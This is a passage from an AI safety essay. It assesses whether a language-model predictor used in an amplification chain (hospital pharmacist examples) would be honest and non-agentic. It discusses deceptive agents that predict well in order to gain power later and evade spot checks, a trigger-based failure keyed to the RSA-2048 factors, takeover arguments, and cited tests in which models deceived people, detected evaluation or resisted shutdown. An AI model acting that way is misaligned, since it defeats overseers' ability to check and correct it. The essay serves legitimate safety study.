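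### When the model has to continue its own record

Most of these tests give the model real people's earlier answers, whereas a chain increasingly gives P its own earlier answers. The clearest evidence on this difference concerns Centaur, a model of human choices that Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. For people outside the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur therefore typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama.

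Centaur also seemed to behave like people when it ran on its own choices. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that its choices in this game didn't change from trial to trial the way people's do. People explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur didn't. In another game, the better machine became the worse one halfway through, and some runs of Centaur never switched machines.

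Namazova and colleagues explain how good prediction can hide this fault. A model that usually repeats the person's last choice will be right on most trials, because people seldom switch. When the person does switch, the new choice enters the record, and the model predicts from that. When the model runs alone, the record contains only its own choices, so it keeps choosing the same machine. A predicted physician could likewise look accurate at every step of real hospital correspondence, yet stick with her first recommendation through a long chain, because the real physician's changes of mind would no longer enter the record.

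Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows the task instructions. They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J, but left the record of the person's choices in place. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical patterns. This result counts less against Centaur as a predictor than as a theory of the mind, because the record showed that the person wasn't always choosing J, and a good predictor should use that evidence. But such patterns can't help much when the question is new and the record of past answers is short.

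*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. A chain could still work if the predicted behaviour were accurate, but developers would have less reason to expect it to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur useful for discovering theories when it simulated a task that had independent trials and was close to Centaur's training data. It recommends using human participants for tasks further from that data. In an amplification tree, by contrast, the questions are unfamiliar and the steps depend on one another.

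### Whether the reasons match

People higher in the tree read a reply's reasons as well as its conclusion, so a correct answer with the wrong reasons can still mislead them. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. The women's reasons helped predict whether they would buy each product. The LLM-simulated reasons sounded plausible but often repeated the product description instead of giving the person's own reasons. A predicted pharmacist might repeat the concerns in the case file and miss one that a real pharmacist would have raised. The study was small, and rating sunscreens is very different from judging a medical case.

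*ThoughtTrace* (2026) had three leading models infer why users of AI systems had sent their latest message. Another model scored the guesses against the users' own explanations. The average was 2.93 out of 5, slightly below the score for partial overlap. Some of the real reasons depended on facts that weren't in the conversation, so no predictor could have inferred them from it. Similarly, a model predicting a pharmacist would miss doubts that came from something she saw on a ward if its input didn't mention it.

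Some evidence suggests a closer match. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed, and found that people and 46 open-weight models made similar mistakes. If P has learned how people make mistakes, its predictions may be accurate in this respect, but the reviewers it predicts will tend to overlook the same errors that real people overlook.

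### Real people in a small tree

Even perfect predictions of people would produce a poor answer if the real people did poor work in the tree. Ought (2020) tested how well people do this kind of work, using human judges and no AI. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

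The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level trees, which averaged about four steps, the method classified 69% of claims correctly. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the settings for these figures after seeing the data, and another reasonable choice lowered accuracy to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they usually leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

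With one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, eight of them because judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument showed that a reviewer was glad a film had spread despite a ban in China, but not that the film's political message was the reason. The opposing expert could only quote the review, so they had no way to point out the gap. True claims failed when the evidence lay in the overall effect of a long passage, which no short quotation conveyed. A hospital's tree would face both problems, since the most important fact about a new drug may be that nobody has run a particular trial.

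These judges had little practice, and Ought expected better instructions and larger trees to help. Some problems also split more naturally into parts. A participant in *solving math problems by relay*, an experiment in passing problems from person to person, recalled one that needed a fast test for prime numbers. Someone could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But an accurate predictor would reproduce the judges' mistakes along with their skills, so better prediction can't make up for people who don't notice when evidence is missing.

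### From five seconds to an hour

Participants in Asano and colleagues' study each made about 443 decisions in a median time of 36 minutes, or about one every five seconds. A node in the tree may represent an hour's work, more than 700 times as long. That work requires choosing subquestions, weighing replies that may conflict, deciding when one knows enough and writing an answer that someone else can use, none of which a survey tests.

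Centaur's closest test used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. Its training data contained no studies of logical reasoning, yet its loss was 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92. At those losses, Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of 19%, and Llama 15%, so neither model predicted most of what people did. Larger models may narrow the gap. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that model size mattered little for experiments like those in the training data, but that larger models made better predictions for other experiments.

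Developers could directly measure the resemblance they need by giving real pharmacists an hour on each of several hundred questions from the tree, with the same case files and replies that the predicted pharmacists receive. They would then compare which subquestions each group asks, how often each admits doubt and which faulty replies each rejects. Having some of the real pharmacists repeat the work later would show how much agreement to expect, as the two-week retest did for the survey. For the reliability argument, developers should also compare how often members of each group disagree with one another.

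Such a test works best near the bottom of the tree, where the questions are small. Near the top, a single reply may summarise the equivalent of fifteen years' work, and no pharmacist has experience of judging work on that scale. Developers could still have real people try, but a close match would not show that either the real or the predicted people had judged the work well. The test also relies on any mismatch being a mistake, rather than something P produces deliberately when nobody is comparing it with real people.

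## Whether the predictor is honest and non-agentic, and whether the burden has moved to it

Comparing predicted pharmacists with real ones shows how P behaves on questions whose answers someone can check. A chain is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so its designers need another reason to trust P there. The usual reason is that P is "only a predictor". This phrase combines two properties, honesty and non-agency, and a system can have either one without the other.

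### Honesty without non-agency, and the reverse

P is honest if every output is its best estimate of what the condition implies. It is non-agentic if it doesn't choose outputs for their effects on the world.

A program that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is non-agentic but not honest. It would give the same answer whatever the consequences, so it can't be choosing its answers to influence events, but it also ignores all the evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal test of whether a predictor is neutral about the consequences of its answers, and a constant predictor like this one passes it.

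A system can also be honest and agentic, for example when a forecast affects its own outcome. Suppose again that forecasts of 50% and 95% for the switch to the new blood thinner would each prove accurate once announced. A system that favoured the drug could always announce 95%. It would be honest, because 95% would be its best estimate of what follows the announcement, but it would also be promoting the drug. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) deals with cases like this, where several predictions are self-consistent and one must be chosen. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses by written rules that people can audit. A chain's program could do the same, or show the hospital both figures.

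A long record of accurate predictions is good evidence that P will be honest in similar cases. It is weaker evidence that P is non-agentic, because a system with aims of its own may also predict accurately as long as accuracy serves those aims.

### The claim under test

A defender of the chain could argue that its safety rests on the predictor, because nobody trains a series of agents. On this argument, the predictor is honest and non-agentic, so the chain is about as safe as the people it predicts.

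Retraining P on the chain's answers would undermine the first step, and the conclusion wouldn't apply to a chain that drifted into predicting an AI author, even if P were perfectly honest. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that the predictor is honest and non-agentic, which is a claim about what a particular training run produced.

### Why prediction may be an easy goal to instil

Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a language model trained to predict is actually a predictor. They list nine things it might be and drop four, including a loose collection of heuristics, because they don't expect these to reach human-level ability. Two of the remaining five are straightforward predictors. Two are agents whose goal is to predict accurately, one on the current answer and the other over the long run. The last is a deceptive agent that predicts well only because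 this helps it gain power later. All five could score well in training.

Their case for expecting a predictor depends on how complicated each goal is to describe. For a model that already has a good picture of the world, the goal of predicting the next observation adds very little complexity. The goal of satisfying human preferences adds a lot, because the model has to pick out what people want from everything else it represents. A deceptive agent can have a very simple goal and work out as it goes along what its developers want to see. It is therefore much simpler than a model that really serves human preferences, but perhaps no simpler than one that really predicts.

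As an invented example, suppose training favours a goal by a factor of two for every bit it saves. If the simplest long-term goal takes 20 bits and prediction takes 25, training favours the deceptive agent by a factor of 32, which other influences on training could easily outweigh. If the comparison is with serving an overseer's preferences instead of prediction, and that takes 1,000 bits, the factor is 2⁹⁸⁰.

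The comparison between an honest predictor and a deceptive agent gets closer when it includes the "camera", the route by which events become training data. An honest predictor has to represent this route and extend it to new situations, such as a world where nobody curates web pages. The simplest way to do this may be to consider every process that could have produced the data, including simulations run by someone hostile. A deceptive agent can avoid the problem by choosing whichever extension would gain it the most power, although it needs some way to track its own success. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, to make the honest predictor easier to learn. They consider getting an honest predictor the easiest problem of its kind among approaches that might be both safe and competitive, but still think it could be quite difficult.

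They also argue that a model can't deceive its developers until it has some understanding of its own situation, and that this awareness helps less with predicting text than with acting in the world. A reader objected that the awareness might become more useful as developers filter training data more strictly. Hubinger replied that it does help in pre-training, but less than in reinforcement learning. If so, a pre-trained predictor would stay safe for longer, though not indefinitely.

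In the chain, P often predicts people who don't exist, such as a pharmacist with thirty years' experience of a drug that came out last spring. Deception would be easier in these cases because nobody can look up what such a person would have written. Hubinger and colleagues have little confidence in spot checks anyway, since a deceptive model might recognise them or gamble that a given answer will go unchecked. They would rather prevent such models from arising.

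### Six arguments that an imitator would be lethal

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation on simpler grounds. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes the system to imitate well. They then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be lethal anyway.

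Three of the arguments involve a planner inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that good prediction requires some part of the system to decide what to think about, and that this part might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation. The simplest model of its own actions therefore covers only effects inside the computation, even if the planner has detailed information about the outside world.

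Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to predict human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that planning something is different from doing it. P can work out which emails a purchasing manager would send without sending them. This reply is less comforting for a chain, because people will act on the plans it produces.

The third argument, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and a different group of coauthors, is that a planner inside the network might imitate well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the planner would have to treat itself as part of a world that continues after the next update to its weights, and nothing about imitation requires it to. Second, during training the planner would only approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating.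 A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner or put its weights to better use. They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network and shared weights complicate it.

The point about wearing away seems stronger to me than the point about a lasting world, but neither is decisive.

A language model's training data includes many pages about how developers train and deploy language models. Hubinger and colleagues list several ways this information could improve the model's predictions, such as by helping it predict other AI systems.

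The other three arguments suggest that an imitator might learn the wrong target. The first is that "achieve the goal optimally" might be a simpler description of its data than "achieve the goal as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that people never act optimally in the relevant sense, so the data would contradict the simpler description. The second is that the imitator might treat its own output as a story in which a superintelligence takes over the world. They reply that a human author could write such a story but wouldn't know how to carry out the takeover. The third is that the imitator might explain its data by supposing that hostile beings broadcast it, which they reject as needlessly complicated.

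These replies make a good case against the claim that imitators will probably cause extinction. The chain's safety requires more than that, since P could avoid causing extinction and still slant its advice on blood thinners. Parts of the case also depend on the imitator copying only one human, and a tree of 88,573 predicted people could have powers that no individual has had. The reply about the story depends on the author being human, but P may predict an AI.

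### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's group wants to build honesty and non-agency into a predictor from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this proposal as "Scientist AI", a system that can only generate theories about the world and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds two requirements for training. The first is to label the data so that "a pharmacist wrote that this interaction is harmless" counts as an observation, while "this interaction is harmless" remains a hypothesis that might explain it. The second is never to reward or select a predictor for the consequences of using its answers. This rules out choosing between two saved versions by checking which one led to better results after release.

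They then give an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous here if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in training favours those particular errors.

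Their example is a mental-health chatbot's filter that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure depends on it. If a single bias produced every error, the share could be close to one in a hundred. A single bias in P could likewise cause errors in every reviewer it predicts.

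Nobody can compute C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that a search for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but not that it is small. Their result covers a single predictor and leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

It also needs an assumption about how the effects of answers add up. The filter withholds any answer that would raise the log odds of harm too much, but many acceptable answers could still combine into an unacceptable result. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% and each of 100 answers raises the log odds by 0.05. If the increases add, the chance of harm reaches 60%. A chain produces thousands of answers for one question, so its developers would have to check the effect of the whole tree.

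This work supports the chain less than one might expect, because its predictor is deliberately unlike P. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pre-trained language model, and they think training a model to imitate human text plausibly leads it to imitate human drives. The 2025 paper expressed less concern about this, and compared Scientist AI to a pre-trained language model because neither is goal-directed. Cohen coauthored both the 2026 paper and the defence of imitation. The two positions are compatible, since an imitator could pick up unwanted drives without being likely to cause extinction.

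Bengio's *Introducing LawZero*, which announced the non-profit that now develops Scientist AI, compares an actor who imitates people with a psychologist who tries to understand them. The psychologist can study a sociopath without behaving like one. In a chain, though, P has to write what the person would write. If the condition implies that the person is a sociopath, the hospital receives a sociopath's letter, even if P is as detached as the psychologist.

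A chain could still use a Scientist AI as its predictor by asking it only what people would write. Bengio and colleagues argue that their design would keep enough information to reproduce ordinary next-word prediction. The hospital could then also ask the system whether the drug interaction is real, and compare its answer with the predicted pharmacist's. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. Its honesty depends on the labelling step, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for that step but no finished algorithm.

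### What good predictions in training leave open

P is itself the product of training, so the chain's safety still depends on what training produces. Hubinger and colleagues concede that developers can't safely use a model for anything if all they know is that they trained it to predict, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

For example, a model might predict accurately until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public cryptography challenge, and then start giving harmful answers. No test would reveal this while nobody could supply the factors. Few people would expect training to produce that exact rule, but it shows why Christiano treats worst-case guarantees, which would rule out unacceptable behaviour on every input, as a separate problem from rewarding good behaviour in training.

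His main hope for such guarantees is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the model not to misbehave on them. This adversary can't just invent factors for RSA-2048, because the model could multiply them and detect the fake. It therefore needs to test the model on a description, such as "a situation in which the model sees RSA-2048 factored", probably by using interpretability tools to work out what the model would do. It must not be allowed to use descriptions that include the failure, such as "a situation in which the model causes a disaster", because no model could pass.

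The method is harder to apply to P than to an assistant trained by IDA. If the assistant gives a misleading reply that the overseer wouldn't have given, it has failed. But P may give a misleading reply because it accurately predicted a person who would mislead. The adversary would have to distinguish this from a dishonest prediction, and the text of the two could be identical.

Some risks also don't require P to have a goal of its own. To predict people who plan, P needs some machinery for planning, and later training could make P use that machinery directly. P might also search internally for an algorithm that solves part of a problem, and run one that turns out to be harmful. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor, unlike an aligned agent, would have no preference for avoiding this. They suggest moving more of the reasoning into visible text, so that no single step needs such a search.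 A chain already works this way, which is a point in favour of small steps.

### Pre-trained models and today's leading systems

Today's leading AI systems are not pure predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how developers train models to imitate human text, then reward them for answers that people approve of. The resulting systems are agents that plan, use tools and carry out long tasks, so the claim that "the predictor is honest and non-agentic" doesn't describe them. A developer who wanted to rely on that claim would need a model from before the reward training.

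Such training might still leave a predictor, but one conditioned to predict a very helpful person. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. Training might discard most of the model of the helpful person and keep only the part that pursues goals. Or the right sort of helpful person might become so complicated to describe that an agent with a simple goal would be easier to learn. Mixing ordinary prediction into the later training, or penalising large departures from the original model, might help prevent the first failure. But developers can't easily tell from the outside whether they have a predictor or an agent.

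Binz and colleagues' experiments on human choices and G. and Lindsey's experiments on models reading their own text favour a pre-trained P for accuracy and for staying in role. But neither set of experiments measured deception or the pursuit of goals, or isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding outputs for their effect on evaluators selects for outputs that steer people. They give flattery as a current example, and cite tests in which leading models deceived people, detected that they were being evaluated or resisted shutdown. These tests are strong evidence against trusting leading systems as they are, but they don't show whether imitation or reward caused the behaviour, because the models had been trained on both.

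A more direct test would compare one model at several stages of training. Developers could have each version predict how real pharmacists answered several hundred past questions, with a note added to half of the questions saying that a large contract depends on the reply. The pharmacists would receive the same notes, since the contract might influence them too. If the notes made predictions less accurate in the versions trained by reward but not in the pre-trained version, developers would have good reason to build P from the pre-trained version.

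### Whether the burden moved, was always there, or grew

IDA and the chain both need a trustworthy predictor, but they differ in what developers have to defend. Under IDA, developers would defend a repeated training procedure, whereas in the chain they have only P to defend. In that sense, the chain moves the burden of proof from the training process to the predictor.

IDA also depends on faithful prediction. Distillation works only if X answers new questions as the assisted overseer would have, and the chain requires the same kind of prediction from P. In the 2018 experiments, H′ also had to predict the human's decisions, so IDA relied on a faithful learner in two places. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano set aside the predictor's reliability, suggested adversarial training as the most plausible solution, and said that the problem affects any approach to corrigibility that uses machine learning.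 He also granted that corrigibility learned this way doesn't adequately protect against such failures, since the learning itself may fail.

IDA already had this requirement, but it gives developers more ways to check whether a model meets it. In every round, a real person answers questions like the ones X will face. She can compare X's answers with her own, add training examples where they differ, and use the previous model to help her inspect the next. P finished learning from existing text before anyone asked about the hospital. Its developers can compare its answers with real pharmacists' answers afterwards, but unless they retrain P, they learn from each mismatch only about that kind of question.

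*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that restores oversight during learning. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the human. For example, a predicted physician might give 50% to recommending the drug and 30% to refusing it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program would ask a real physician and learn from her answer. The imitator asks less often as it learns, so most of a large tree could run without help, but real people would still struggle with the questions near the top.

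Whether the burden grew depends on which version of IDA one compares with the chain. Imitative IDA and the chain need the same kind of faithful learner, but there is less evidence that the chain has one, so its burden is heavier. IDA trained by reward requires something harder, because its model has to serve the overseer even where it could score better by exploiting her ignorance. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that prediction is a much simpler goal to instil, a purely pre-trained P may carry a lighter burden than reward-trained IDA.

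### One audit or many

The chain's developers can concentrate their checks on one set of weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newly trained model has a 2% chance of a dangerous fault and that an audit misses half of such faults. Ten generations of IDA with one audit each leave a 9.6% chance that at least one fault gets through. If the chain's developers instead audit P ten times, and the audits fail independently, the chance is 0.002%.

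Audits that use the same tools won't fail independently. If one fault in five is undetectable with any available tool, the chance stays at about 0.4% no matter how many audits the developers run. That is still far lower than 9.6%, but the comparison leaves out some of IDA's advantages. IDA's first models are weak and fairly easy to examine, and each later one is meant to be only a little stronger than the system that helps to audit it. P is at full strength from the start, and the developers have no such system to help them audit it.

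Fixed weights also mean that if someone finds wording that makes P's pharmacists give dangerous advice, the wording will keep working until the developers change P or filter it out. Developers will eventually want a better P, and every replacement needs a full audit. A chain that keeps up with progress in AI will therefore also go through a series of models, even if none of them trains the next.

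### Whether imitation can do enough to matter

Some critics think this effort would protect a system too weak to be worth protecting. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes predicts that AI built by IDA would be only background to the arrival of superintelligence, much as search engines are. He gives part of his reasoning in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). A pharmacist who studies an unfamiliar class of drugs for a year finishes with ideas she didn't have at the start. A model that learned to imitate her before that year can reproduce how she thought then, but to reproduce how she thinks afterward, it would have to do the learning itself.

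*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes an older version of the objection. It argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency, so imitation is unlikely to stay competitive. The paper adds that imitators might still serve as research assistants and help with other alignment work.

The natural reply is that a chain can learn through its text, since predicted people can write down what they find out and people predicted in later calls can read it. Byrnes doubts that a longer record would help, because he thinks the ideas a person would reach after long study are far outside what the model can represent. The tree is a partial answer, since many people working for an hour each may find what one person would need a year to find. This depends on whether they can pass on new ideas in notes, and the results of Ought's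 experiment with film reviews were not encouraging.

Developers could also fine-tune the model occasionally on its own reasoning, which some readers of Byrnes's post thought might be enough. Byrnes answers that the learning would then come from the training loop, not from imitation. For a chain, fine-tuning would also mean giving up a fixed P and accepting the problems of retraining.

A commenter on the earlier post thought the objection was already out of date, citing GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of an open problem from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. That result is good evidence against low estimates of what AI systems can do, but weaker evidence of what imitation can do, because leading systems get part of their ability from reward training.

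Bengio and colleagues reply to a related worry, that any competitive system must act as well as predict. They would have separate code run searches, call tools and gather evidence, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. A chain's program could do the same for P, looking up trial results or starting a statistical analysis whenever a predicted person asked it to. The chain could then do more, but this wouldn't give P the new ideas that Byrnes says it lacks.

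The objection hardly matters for the hospital, because a chain that matched a good committee of pharmacists would be useful even if it never produced an original idea. It matters much more if chains are meant to do the research that leading AI systems now do. The obvious way to make them capable of that research is to train P further by reward, but the case for P's honesty is weakest when it has been trained that way.
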